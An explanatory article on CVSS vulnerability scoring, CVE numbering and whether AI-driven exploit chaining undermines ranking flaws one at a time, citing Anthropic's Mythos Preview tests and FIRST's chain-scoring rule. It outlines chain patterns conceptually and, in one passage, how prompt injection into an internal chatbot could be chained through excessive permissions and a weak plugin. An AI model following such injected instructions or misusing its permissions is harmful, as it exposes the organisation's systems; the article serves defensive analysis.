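# Vulnerability severity scores and automated exploit chaining

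## What a severity score measures and what an exploit chain is

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. Large organisations have more flaws than they can repair at once, so their security teams must decide which to repair first. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of each flaw by itself from 0 to 10. However, attackers often use several flaws in a sequence called an exploit chain, where exploiting one flaw makes it possible to exploit the next. Each flaw in the chain is a link. AI systems can now find and join links with little human labour, which has intensified an older disagreement about whether scores for single flaws are a good guide to what to repair first.

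### From a discovery to a CVE number

A flaw usually gets a number before it gets a score. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has kept a public list of flaws since 1999. The non-profit MITRE maintains the list under US government sponsorship, according to *CVEs and the NVD Process* by NIST, the US standards agency. MITRE shares the numbering with CVE Numbering Authorities, which are software makers, open-source projects, research groups and national response teams that the programme has authorised. A vendor normally numbers the flaws in its own products, as OpenAI (2025) does. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority Operational Rules* (2025), the authority whose scope best fits the product gets the first chance to number a flaw. If the flaw is already public and that authority declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether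 the flaw is real and, if it is, have someone else number it. MITRE typically steps in when the supplier has no numbering authority.

The same rules settle what counts as one flaw, and here chains first come into it. The test is whether a developer could fix one problem without fixing the other. A memory error that occurs only when a particular arithmetic error occurs gets a single number together with it. Two flaws with separate fixes should get separate numbers, and this holds even if attackers only ever use them as a pair. The catalogue therefore splits a chain into its links before anyone has scored anything. (These are the terms of version 4.1.0, from May 2025; the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* came later.)

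The number of CVEs is growing fast, from 48,171 in 2025 (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026) to more than 100,000 in 2026 by 18 November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). A six-month trial lets leading AI companies number flaws they find in other suppliers' products if a human validates the findings and the supplier has no numbering authority of its own (CVE Program, *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*). The programme's board confirmed in August that the trial works within the existing rules (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2026), so an AI company that reports a chain should still get one number for each link that can be fixed separately.

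### The base score

CVSS belongs to FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports incident response teams. The current version, specified in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), dates from November 2023. The base score, the part most people see, depends only on fixed properties of the flaw. An analyst chooses values for eleven base metrics, five about how the attack works and six about what it does.

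Attack vector is where the attack must come from: anywhere on the internet, the same local network, the machine itself (by running commands or getting a file opened there), or physical contact with the machine. Attack complexity is high if the attacker must first bypass a built-in defence or obtain a secret particular to that target. Attack requirements are obstacles that don't exist for security reasons, such as a race condition, where success depends on timing the attacker cannot fully control. Privileges required is the access the attacker needs beforehand (none, an ordinary user's, or an administrator's). User interaction is what another person must do, if anything. Opening a malicious web page counts as passive interaction, and dismissing a security warning counts as active interaction.

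The remaining six metrics measure the losses an attack causes. Confidentiality is lost when the attacker reads data, integrity when the attacker alters it, and availability when legitimate users can no longer access the system. The analyst rates each loss as high, low or none, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other system the damage reaches.

FIRST does not turn these choices into a number by adding up points. Its working group sorted some 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 groups of comparable severity, had experts compare the groups, and arranged them from least to most severe. Experts then placed the borders between the severity bands so as to agree with version 3, and FIRST spread the groups in each band over the scores available there. A flaw starts from the top score *S* of its group and loses a little for each way in which it falls short of the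 worst case in that group:

score = *S* − mean of (*gap* × *d* / *D*)

The mean is taken over sets of related metrics. For each set, *gap* is the difference in score between the flaw's group and the next one down, *d* is the number of single steps between the flaw and the worst case in its own group, and *D* is the largest number of steps possible. A set with no group below it is left out of the mean. A CVSS score is therefore an expert ranking written as a decimal. The experts FIRST consulted judged a flaw at 8.0 to be more severe than one at 4.0, but nobody measured it to be twice as severe.

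The severity bands are none (0.0), low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 to 10.0). They do not represent a probability of attack or a sum of money, and FIRST sets no repair deadline for any of them. FIRST requires publishers to include the CVSS vector, a string of the chosen values, alongside the score. For example, if a flaw gives a remote stranger complete control of a device but harms nothing beyond it, the vector begins with a label for the CVSS version, followed by `AV:N`, for an attack vector of "network". The other base metrics follow in a fixed order, ending with `SA:N`, for no loss of availability on any other system.

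The vector contains much more information than the score, because there are only 101 possible scores and many very different flaws must share each one.

The organisation that maintains the product, or a third party acting for it, normally sets the base values. In principle, NIST used to add its own score to every CVE through its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It stopped doing this for every CVE on 15 April 2026 (NIST, 2026). Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST had not cleared a backlog dating from early 2024. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software used within the federal government, and flaws in a defined class of critical software. It no longer routinely rescores flaws that a numbering authority has already scored. For many flaws the vendor's score is now the only one, and some have no score in the NVD. In August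 NIST asked for public comment on modernising the database for AI-powered vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

### Threat, environment and the difference between severity and risk

A base score is the same for everyone who runs the software. Two other groups of metrics, threat and environmental, adjust it, and FIRST leaves both to the organisation that has to do the repairs. The only threat metric, exploit maturity, records whether attackers are using the flaw or have tools for it, only proof-of-concept code is public, or neither is known. The environmental metrics let an analyst override any base value to fit local conditions and state how much the affected machine matters. A score made from base metrics alone is called CVSS-B. Adding threat metrics makes it CVSS-BT, adding environmental metrics makes it CVSS-BE, and adding both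 makes it CVSS-BTE. Supplemental metrics, such as whether an attacker could automate the attack across many targets, never change the score.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* works through an example with the same flaw that gives a remote stranger complete control of a device. Each row keeps the changes from the rows before it.

| Local fact added | Score |
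|---|---|
| None (CVSS-B) | 9.3 |
| A firewall protects the system | 8.7 |
| An intrusion prevention system covers this attack | 7.7 |
| The system is not always running | 7.7 |
| Only administrators have the necessary access | 7.3 |
| Proof-of-concept code exists, but no reported attacks (CVSS-BTE) | 6.4 |

The flaw's rating has dropped from critical to medium. (The guide labels the last row "Unproven", but the vector beside it has the value for proof-of-concept.) The fourth row doesn't change the score because CVSS groups attack complexity and attack requirements into one set with only two levels, and the intrusion prevention system has already moved the flaw to the lower level. With more safeguards and no known exploit code, the same flaw scores 0.1.

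The fall is that large because CVSS uses the worst value wherever an organisation enters nothing. A CVSS-B score is therefore what the flaw would get if attackers were already using it against a machine of the highest importance. According to FIRST, only three to five per cent of CVEs have known exploits.

Severity is how bad a flaw is in itself, whoever runs the software. Risk is how likely someone is to use it against a given organisation, and how much harm that would do. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) states in a section heading that the base score measures severity, not risk. Christopher Turner, an adviser to the NVD programme, said in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed* that organisations tend to rely on the base metrics alone, which he called "simply incorrect". FIRST's own consumer guide presents the enriched score (CVSS-BTE) as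 a risk estimate, whereas its specification treats the score as one input to a risk assessment and puts financial losses, regulation and the number of affected customers outside CVSS. The specification's wording is safer, because even a CVSS-BTE score doesn't include the probability that anyone will attack a given organisation.

### Two kinds of chain

Some chains stay on a single machine. For example, an attack on a web browser might need three flaws. The first leaks information about the computer's memory. The attacker uses that information and a second flaw to get past a memory defence and run code inside the browser's sandbox, a compartment that limits what the code can touch. A third flaw lets the attacker break out of the sandbox and take over the machine. All three are defects in published software, so each can have a CVE number and a score.

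The individual scores would not closely reflect the severity of the whole attack, though. The leak alone exposes only some confidential information, so it rates low on impact. The flaw that depends on the leak is rated high for attack complexity because the attacker needs some other means of getting past the defence. In FIRST's worked example, that one change lowers a flaw's score from 8.7 to 7.7. A flaw also scores lower if the attacker needs a foothold, meaning some limited access, before using it. CVSS does give full weight to some losses that matter mainly for what they allow next. A stolen administrator password, for example, counts as a high loss of confidentiality. Some later links also score high. In the same guide, a flaw that gives total control, but only to someone already at the console, still gets 8.6. The links most likely to sit near the bottom of a repair queue are therefore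 the ones that do little damage alone.

Other chains run across a network. The attacker gains a foothold on one machine, finds a password or access key there, uses it to log in to a second machine, and continues until they can reach something valuable. Some steps may exploit software flaws, but often the link is a stolen credential or a misconfiguration, such as an account with far more access than its owner needs. Many of these have no CVE number. Under the CVE Program's rules, insecure default settings count as vulnerabilities, but ordinary, well-understood configuration changes by an authorised user should not. Flaws in software that was never publicly available, including most of what a company writes for its own use, should not get numbers either. *The CVE Program Explained*, a guide for people who report flaws, gives the example that a database injection flaw in a web framework qualifies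 but one company's misconfigured storage bucket does not. Anything without a CVE number normally has no published score, so a complete and correct list of scored flaws can still leave out half the steps of an intrusion.

CVSS also takes the attacker's starting position as given. When an analyst sets privileges required, they don't consider how the attacker got those privileges, and under impact FIRST counts only what the attacker gains beyond the access they already had. If an attacker who could already read a system's data can now change it as well, only the loss of integrity counts. This is sensible for describing one flaw, since otherwise the same access would be counted several times. But it means the score leaves out how one flaw can give an attacker the access needed to exploit the next. The firewall in the table has a similar problem. It lowers the score because an attacker must now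 be on the local network, but an attacker who has compromised any neighbouring machine is already there. FIRST has a separate rule for rating chains, but the scores in an ordinary repair queue are for single flaws.

Real intrusions can combine the two kinds, with a short chain on one machine giving the attacker a foothold for a long chain across the network. The two still need separate treatment because better CVE scoring could in principle address the first kind, but it can't account for steps in the second that have no CVE.

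### Three uses of a score, and four positions

People who argue over whether CVSS works often have different uses in mind. One is telling others, in a standard form, how an attacker reaches a flaw and what is lost. Another is deciding which flaws to repair first, though FIRST itself says that an organisation using base scores alone may prioritise poorly. The third is compliance, where an auditor or a contract ties a repair deadline to a score or band. FIRST's guide addresses auditors who work with PCI-DSS, the security standard for payment cards, and FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services.

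A severity score can work for one use and fail for another. A vector may describe a memory leak accurately, yet the leak may stay unpatched for a year because its score puts it low in the queue. Deadlines need a number that two parties can check and neither can easily manipulate, so the rigidity of a base score is an advantage there. An environmental adjustment may be more accurate, but someone has to document it and perhaps get a manager to approve it. If deadlines apply only to vulnerabilities rated high or above, the medium-severity links in a chain have no deadline, even when the organisation complies fully.

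There are four positions on these uses. The first is that scoring flaws one at a time no longer works, because AI makes it easy to join flaws that look harmless separately. Defenders of CVSS hold that it still describes severity, as it was designed to, and that the failures come from treating a base score as a measure of risk. A third group would keep ranking single flaws but use better ways to assess each one, such as evidence of attacks (the KEV catalogue), forecasts of exploitation (EPSS) or a decision table in place of a score (SSVC). The fourth position is that teams should rank attack paths, the whole routes from an attacker's starting point to a valuable target, and first make the repairs that cut the most routes on a map called an attack graph.

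## The case that scoring flaws one at a time has stopped working

The argument against scoring flaws one at a time has five premises:

1. Severity scores rate each flaw in isolation.
2. Attackers combine flaws.
3. A chain can do more harm than any single link in it.
4. Building a chain used to take scarce skill and time.
5. AI removes that limit.

If all five are true, a team that fixes the highest-scored flaws first leaves attackers plenty of low-scored ones to combine, and can no longer count on the effort of combining them to keep attackers away. Luke Stephens gives the fullest version of this argument in *Vulnerability Prioritization Is Broken*, a post for HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outside researchers to report flaws. Stephens founded Haksec, a consultancy that attacks clients' systems to test them, and HackerContent, a marketing agency for security brands. The post ends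 by recommending HackerOne's triage service, which checks and sorts reported flaws, so both Stephens and HackerOne gain if readers accept the argument.

### Three minor findings and one critical report

Stephens' main example is a web application he tested a few years ago, where he found three weaknesses in one afternoon. The first let an outsider make the application's server send requests, though only to internal addresses. The second revealed the names of internal machines. The third was a cloud role, a set of permissions attached to the server, that allowed much more than the server needed. Rated separately, these were a medium, a low and an informational finding (an observation that seems to need no repair on its own). Together they gave him credentials for the company's cloud environment, so he reported them as one critical finding.

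A team working through a queue sorted by severity would have reached the three findings at different times, if at all, and nothing in the queue would have connected them. The example therefore supports the first three premises well.

However, this example has less to do with CVSS than it first appears. If the company had written the application itself, none of the three weaknesses would have had a CVE number or a published score, so better scores would not have helped. The example also predates AI chaining, so it can't support the last premise. Stephens found the three weaknesses in only an afternoon, so the main constraint in this case was skill rather than time.

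### Old premises and new ones

Stephens calls the usual "CVSS is dead" commentary lazy and says the system does what it was designed to do, which is to describe flaws consistently. He objects to teams sorting flaws by base score and calling the result prioritisation. He also applies the first premise to the signals that many people recommend instead. EPSS forecasts the exploitation of one CVE, the KEV catalogue lists flaws one by one, and even an environmental score leaves out the other flaws nearby. He thinks a team that combines all three is ahead of most, but says "each one scores the finding in isolation".

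The argument's supporters mostly rely on professional experience for the premise that attackers combine flaws. Stephens writes that "chaining is the whole game". In *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026), Rocky Giglio, who runs the security services firm Cloud Security Pros, said that repairing only the highest-scored flaws leaves a backlog that attackers may now be able to chain. At a conference covered in GovInsider's *Why AI is making ‘low-severity’ vulnerabilities more dangerous*, Siddharth Deshpande of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, warned that AI agents can help attackers join several low-severity flaws. Mok Chuan-Hao, who commands the Singapore Armed Forces' Cyber Defence Group and has no product to sell, added that a chain can start in a neighbouring organisation's weaker system.

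None of them gives a figure for how often intrusions rely on low-scored flaws, and the argument depends on that figure. If most real chains include at least one high-scored flaw, a team that fixes the highest-scored flaws first will break most chains without knowing they exist.

The premise about harm is the strongest. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain it for Linux in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. A single flaw often permits only one forbidden action, such as reading protected memory or writing to it, and neither is much use alone when all the defences are on. An attacker who can do both may be able to take over the machine. The harm depends on how the flaws fit together, so adding or averaging their scores doesn't measure it. This dependence also weakens the attack, because fixing one flaw makes the others useless unless the attacker has a substitute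 for it.

All of this was true long before AI systems could chain flaws, and teams sorted by severity anyway. The claim that the method has *stopped* working therefore depends on the last two premises, about skill, time and AI.

### Friction and hard barriers

Stephens explains why sorting by severity used to be tolerable. Chaining flaws took an expert with time and a good knowledge of the target, so attackers reserved it for targets that were worth the effort. "That scarcity is what made severity-sorted queues survivable," he writes. A medium-severity flaw at position 200 in the queue could always do harm when combined with two others, but somebody had to notice that they fitted together, and most targets didn't justify that work.

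Carlini and colleagues state this idea more generally. They work at Anthropic, which built Claude Mythos Preview and sells AI models, and their post encourages defenders to use such models. They had spent about a month testing how well Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws. They distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from defences that make it impossible without some further advantage. A model run at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly, so they expect that defences whose value comes "primarily from friction rather than hard barriers" may become considerably weaker. Hard barriers remain worth having. Their examples include KASLR, which puts the core of the operating system, the kernel, at a random place in memory, and W^X, a rule that no region of memory may be both writable and executable.

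The argument concerns defences built into software, but it fits the labour of chaining flaws even better. That labour is pure friction. It made most attacks too much work to be worthwhile but blocked none, so it should be among the first protections to weaken.

CVSS scores may also partly reflect friction. For example, a flaw that depends on a race condition scores lower, but that obstacle matters less to an attacker who can easily try thousands of times. This extends the argument of Carlini and colleagues, who do not discuss CVSS, and nobody has measured the size of the effect.

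Hard barriers limit the argument, because even a patient attacker cannot use a link that does not exist. If a web server has no connection to the payroll system, an attacker cannot combine ten minor flaws on the server to steal salaries. In one case from Anthropic's tests, the model found many Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. Ranking flaws by single scores should therefore fail worst where flaws can be linked in many ways and the only obstacle is tedious work, as on a large internal network where most machines can reach each other.

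The distinction between hard barriers and friction is less clear than the names suggest. KASLR withstands repeated attempts alone, and Carlini and colleagues list it as a hard barrier, yet they also describe how an attacker gets past it by using a second flaw that leaks the kernel's location. Such leaks tend to score low, so the strength of a hard barrier can depend on whether someone fixes the low-scored flaws around it. This supports Stephens' case more than the point about friction does.

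### Whether AI removes the limit

Stephens gives two reasons for the last premise. First, in his own work, AI tools combine many supposedly low-value findings into chains that still surprise him. Second, he cites HackerOne's 2025 report on its programmes. Reports of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that an AI system reads, rose 540% in a year. Reports of excessive agency, where an AI system has more permissions than its task needs, rose 233%, and reports of insecure plugin design rose 212%. He describes how an attacker could combine the three by injecting instructions into an internal chatbot, misusing its permissions, and going through a badly isolated plugin to reach systems that nobody meant to connect to a chat window.

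These figures do not establish his point, because they count flaws that people reported in AI products. They don't measure whether AI systems chain flaws together or whether attackers have chained these ones. At most they suggest that there are more flaws that could be chained. Some of the rise must come from companies deploying more AI products for researchers to test.

Anthropic's tests are better evidence, since Mythos Preview chained two, three and sometimes four flaws on a single machine, in one case for under $2,000 and in less than a day. Anthropic at first limited the model to selected partners through Project Glasswing, which was meant to give defenders a head start. That head start was short, since by October, Alspach reports, there had been further advances from OpenAI and in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

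"Removes" is still a stronger word than the evidence supports. A chain on one machine is a different task from a route across a company's network, and in some cases Anthropic's staff worked with the model to make its attacks more severe. But the argument depends only on the cost of chaining falling below what an ordinary target is worth to an attacker. For some kinds of chain, a price of $2,000 is already low enough to put many more organisations within reach.

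### Giving up on ranking altogether

Stephens still wants a ranked queue. He would order it by proof that a flaw is exploitable in the organisation's own environment and by what the flaw connects to, so that a medium-severity flaw in a dangerous chain goes to the top. Shimon Tolts, chief executive of the security company Copperhelm, goes further, saying in an interview for *Are CVSS Scores Becoming an Obsolete Metric?* (Roche, 2026) that "prioritization is dead". He called severity labels irrelevant and said "timeframes are a liability", because an organisation with a 30-day repair deadline is exposed for 30 days.

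Tolts' reasons are weaker than his conclusion. He takes the cutback in scoring at the National Vulnerability Database as proof that CVSS is becoming obsolete, but NIST responded to its backlog by prioritising some flaws over others. Tolts also told Roche that what matters is whether a flaw is "actually exploitable in your specific environment", but that is a reason to replace one ranking with another. His point about deadlines is true, but a deadline is only an upper limit, and abolishing it does not make a team repair anything sooner.

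In CSO Online's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* (2026), Ramy Houssaini, chief cyber solutions officer at Cloudflare, called both CVSS and EPSS "fundamentally outdated" and said that organisations should instead move to real-time defence, because AI has cut the time attackers need to minutes. This is close to what Cloudflare sells. Its products block hostile traffic before it reaches customers' systems, and Cloudflare (2026) has announced a vulnerability product under the heading "Active defense".

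Houssaini was wrong to say that EPSS relies on lagging, 30-day historical data. The 30 days are the period that EPSS forecasts, and new scores come out daily. The concern about speed is more serious. The same CSO Online article cites a Zero Day Clock forecast that the average time from a flaw's discovery to its exploitation will fall from 2.3 years in 2018 to one hour in 2026 and one minute by 2028. If that is even roughly right, no repair queue will be fast enough for the flaws attackers choose. However, the average only includes flaws that somebody exploits, and most flaws are never exploited. Defenders with only an hour to act will have a greater need to predict which ones will be.

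Real-time defence is clearly useful where repair is impossible. In GovInsider, Deshpande advises isolating mainframes, industrial control systems and other old equipment that governments and banks can't stop for long enough to patch, or blocking the attack at the network. Either measure breaks the chain while the flaw remains. If the argument about friction holds, isolation should last longer than a filter that recognises known attacks, because isolation removes the route, while an AI agent can keep varying its attack until something gets past the filter. Someone still has to decide which systems to isolate first.

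### How much defenders can repair

The proposal to fix everything quickly depends on how much defenders can repair. The telecoms company Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026), concludes that security teams often face more flaws than they have time to patch.

Verizon measured repairs to flaws in the KEV catalogue, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already used. CISO Platform summarises the results. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) adds detail from Qualys, which sells repair tools and gave Verizon more than a billion repair records. An instance is one flaw on one machine.

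| Repair of KEV flaws | 2024 | 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws fully repaired | 38% | 26% | CISO Platform |
| Median time to full repair | 32 days | 43 days | CISO Platform |
| Flaws facing the median organisation | 11 | 16 | CISO Platform |
| Instances still open 28 days after listing | 27% | 35% | Abbasi |
| Total instances | 295.8 million | 527.3 million | Abbasi |

Organisations closed about two thirds of instances within 28 days but fully repaired only about a quarter of flaws, presumably because a flaw doesn't count as fully repaired if even one machine still has it. Abbasi found that 9% of instances, about 47 million, had no near-term prospect of repair.

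Defenders had not slowed down either. According to Abbasi, they closed more instances in 2025 than in any earlier year, and the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days. But the number of instances grew faster than the number closed. Some of that growth could come from Qualys monitoring more machines, since Abbasi gives totals rather than a rate per machine, but that alone would not explain why a larger share stayed open. Verizon's report suggests that the data may show a "speed of light" for repair, a maximum speed for any process that has to wait for human checks, approvals and scheduled maintenance.

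All this happened before the AI surge. The report covers breaches up to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), about five months before Anthropic described Mythos Preview. The flaws were also the ones that most deserved to be fixed first, and the median organisation had only 16 of them. If organisations can't fix all of those, they won't fix every flaw they have. This is also a problem for people who favour better ranking, because these flaws were ranked well and organisations still did not finish fixing them.

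Software makers have since begun releasing far more fixes. On 13 October 2026, Microsoft patched more than 1,400 flaws, exceeding the 1,261 it fixed in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). September's total of nearly 1,000 was already about ten times the usual monthly number. Microsoft attributes the number of discoveries to large language models. Companies often have to spend staff time testing updates before installing them, in case a fix breaks other software.

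The October release also shows how much a team can gain by choosing which flaws to fix first. Microsoft rated at least 78 of the flaws critical, and attackers were already using only one. Krebs quotes Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, who noted that just 26 Microsoft flaws had entered the KEV catalogue so far in 2026, a year in which Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000. Reguly would start with those 26. Stephens could answer that the catalogue records what attackers did before chaining became easy. The number of flaws also overstates the work of patching, because Microsoft bundles many Windows fixes into a single update. A team that installs the update fixes minor and critical flaws together and doesn't need to rank them. For such software, "install everything promptly" is reasonable advice, and Carlini and colleagues recommend automatic updates wherever possible.

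Updating quickly helps only once a fix exists, and for much open-source software there isn't one. In April 2026, according to Carlini and colleagues, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found, partly because checking each report takes time. A later count in eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* found 75 patches for 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported. Part of the gap was due to the 90 days that maintainers normally get, but some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months. It found that the published data covered only a small fraction of the findings and contained many discrepancies, so the current share of repaired flaws is uncertain.

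Large companies have coped better. Anthropic reported in an update on the programme that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Small projects can't hire enough people to keep up. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, attributes the closure of two bug-reporting programmes, one run by the data-transfer tool cURL and one by HackerOne, to a backlog they could not handle.

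It may not be possible to fix every flaw. The security researcher Dan Geer once asked whether flaws in software are sparse or dense, a question that O'Reilly revisits in light of AI discoveries. A repair noticeably reduces the number of flaws left for attackers only if they are sparse. The recent volume of discoveries suggests they are dense, at least in large and old programs. If so, an attacker who loses one link in a chain can often find another that does the same job, and hard barriers are worth more than any single repair.

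For now, even the people closest to the surge in AI-discovered flaws rank their work. To avoid flooding maintainers, Anthropic has human experts check the most severe flaws it finds before reporting them. CSO Online reports that Anthropic advises defenders to patch the KEV list first, then everything above a chosen EPSS threshold. The security vendor Cymulate looked at the same flood of discoveries as Tolts and concluded that prioritisation "becomes more important than ever". Jason Lewkowicz of the consultancy Accenture told Alspach that about 80% of client conversations were at first about patching faster, which he compared to playing whack-a-mole. He said about 80% are now about rethinking the whole approach, on which Accenture sells advice.

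Ranking is hard to avoid, but Stephens' argument still applies because any ranking postpones some repairs. In June 2026 CISA told US federal agencies to set repair deadlines by asking four questions about each flaw: whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers have used the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and whether it gives them total control. If every answer is no, the repair can wait for the next system upgrade. At one large agency, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA found that only 1% of instances needed repair within three days and that more than 60% could wait. For a flaw that lets an intruder take one more step inside a network, the answer to all four questions could easily be no.

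## The case that CVSS still does the job it was built for

FIRST, which maintains CVSS, agrees with much of the case against sorting flaws by base score. Its head, Chris Gibson, told The Register that using base scores alone to set priorities is "the least apt and accurate" method, a remark repeated in VentureBeat's *CVSS scored these two Palo Alto CVEs as manageable* (2026). The defence of CVSS is that organisations treat one part of the standard as the whole. On this view, they could already adjust scores for threats and local conditions, and score chains using a rule FIRST has published.

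### What FIRST asks users to do

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that a score's usefulness for setting priorities is "directly proportional" to the metrics behind it. FIRST designed several changes in version 4.0 to encourage people to use more than the base score. It wants every displayed score to carry a label such as CVSS-B or CVSS-BTE, so that readers can tell whether a 9.3 accounts for local conditions. It also dropped two of the three old threat metrics, which analysts usually filled in the same way. The remaining one, exploit maturity, now has a larger effect on the score because people had complained that many base scores were too high.

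FIRST expects organisations to do most of this automatically. Suppose a scan of 100 servers produces a list of flaws with base scores, and the organisation's asset database records how much each server matters and whether it faces the internet. Software can combine the list with the database and adjust the score of every flaw on every server. In its 2026 guide for organisations that use the scores, FIRST suggests adding threat information before environmental information, because good threat data is free and each organisation has to produce its own environmental data.

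This is a good answer to the complaint that base scores ignore local conditions, but it helps less with chains. Every example adjustment in the 2026 guide lowers a score. Threat information lowers the score of any flaw without a known exploit, including many minor flaws that nobody has yet combined with others.

An analyst can also use the environmental metrics to raise a score. If a team knows that outsiders can easily get an ordinary account on a machine, it can record that exploiting a flaw there requires no privileges. The flaw's score then accounts for the earlier step in the chain, but only if the team has already noticed the connection.

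### How FIRST scores a chain

FIRST's advice on scoring chains is older than the AI surge. Its *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* had a section on "vulnerability chaining", and section 3.6 of the version 4.0 guide covers attacks that use several flaws to compromise one host or application. The analyst lists each flaw with its own score, then scores the chain by combining the least restrictive exploitability values, which describe how the attack works, with the most damaging impact values.

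FIRST gives an example with two flaws. Flaw A gives an attacker complete control of a machine, but only if they already have an ordinary account on it. Flaw B lets anyone on the internet run code on the machine once a user there does something passive, such as opening a page, but the damage is low. An attacker can use B to run code as a local user, which is what A requires, and then use A to take control of the machine. The chain has the exploitability of B and the impact of A.

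| Metric | Flaw A (local) | Flaw B (remote) | Chain, B then A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Local | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low | Low |
| Attack requirements | None | None | None |
| Privileges required | Ordinary user's | None | None |
| User interaction | None | Passive | Passive |
| All three losses on the vulnerable system | High | Low | High |
| All three losses on other systems | None | None | None |
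| **Score** | 8.5 | 5.3 | 8.7 |

Each column describes one vector in words. FIRST gives the vectors for this example but not their scores, which come from applying the version 4.0 formula. Elsewhere in the guide, FIRST gives an identical vector the same score of 8.5.

The chain score matters most for the remote flaw. Its own score of 5.3 is only medium, so the fix could wait for months, whereas the chain's 8.7 reflects what an attacker could do by combining it with the local flaw. The local flaw was already rated high, so a team fixing flaws in order of severity would repair it early and break the chain without knowing it existed. FIRST's example is therefore an easy case, and the critics are more worried about chains in which no link scores high.

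### Where the rule falls short

The chain scores only 0.2 more than the local flaw alone, although anyone on the internet can start the chain and the local flaw requires an account on the machine. The scores are close because the formula puts both in the same one of its 270 groups, where the top score is 8.7. The chain is a worst case for that group, so it gets the full 8.7. The local flaw loses 0.2 because its attack vector is local rather than network, which puts it two steps below the worst case. FIRST intended adjustments within a group to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking, so a difference of 0.2 is too small to mean much.

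The wording of the rule also doesn't quite match the example. FIRST's own vector for the chain correctly requires user interaction, because the remote flaw depends on a user doing something. FIRST has in effect copied all the exploitability values of that flaw, the first link in the chain. An analyst who instead took the least restrictive value of every metric would choose "no user interaction", because the local flaw needs none, and the chain would score 9.3, which is critical.

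Copying the first link's values is wrong when a later link has an obstacle of its own. Suppose the local flaw also depended on winning a race condition. The attacker would still have to win it after getting in, so the chain's vector should include it, and the score would be 7.7. Copying the remote flaw's values would leave the score at 8.7. A better rule would count every obstacle that an earlier link does not remove. But this requires the analyst to understand how the links fit together, which is most of the work of finding the chain.

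The most serious limit concerns impact. For each kind of loss, the chain gets the worst value found in any of its links. If one link lets the attacker read everything and another lets them change everything, the chain's score correctly reflects both losses. But it can't reflect a loss that no single link causes. If no link has an impact above low, the chain cannot score above 6.9, the top of the medium band, even if the attacker ends up in full control. Stephens reported his three minor findings together as critical, but if an analyst had rated the impact of each as low or none, FIRST's rule would have rated the chain no higher than medium.

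An analyst can get around this by rating the outcome of the whole chain as if it were one flaw. The guide doesn't forbid that, since FIRST says only that combining the scores is "acceptable" and describes its advice on chaining as guidance rather than a formal metric. The direct rating would usually be more accurate, but nobody could calculate it from the scores of the individual flaws, so software could not produce it from an ordinary list of them.

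The rule also works only for chains the analyst already knows about, and FIRST offers no procedure for finding them. A machine with 100 open flaws has 9,900 ordered pairs to consider, not counting longer chains.

FIRST offers a partial remedy. An analyst who cannot name a specific chain may list the general types of flaw that attackers often combine with the one in question. This warns users without helping attackers much. The analyst may also publish a machine-readable list of related CVE numbers or weakness types. If software makers did this routinely, a company could search its systems for matching flaws. That would be a step towards an attack graph, though only for flaws on a single host or application. The rule does not cover a route across a network through stolen passwords, and researchers have developed other ways of scoring whole paths.

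### How far ahead an analyst may look

Section 3.3 of the guide also limits how much of an attack an analyst may count when rating a single flaw. The impact must be a reasonable final outcome that the analyst is confident an attacker can achieve. FIRST illustrates this with two flaws that both reveal the administrator's password. If a web server reveals it to a stranger on the internet, the analyst counts only a loss of confidentiality, because the stranger may have nowhere to use the password. But if an operating system reveals it to someone with an ordinary account, the analyst counts high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, because that person can log back in as administrator.

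So an analyst may follow an attack beyond the flaw itself, but only through steps they know to be open to the attacker. Without some such limit, analysts could rate almost any flaw as critical by imagining a second one, which would make the scores uninformative. A contributor to XWiki, an open-source wiki, faced this question in a forum discussion titled *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*. FIRST treats a visitor's browser as a further system that some website flaws can harm. The contributor could not see how an attacker would harm the browser without another flaw in it, "which I think we shouldn't assume".

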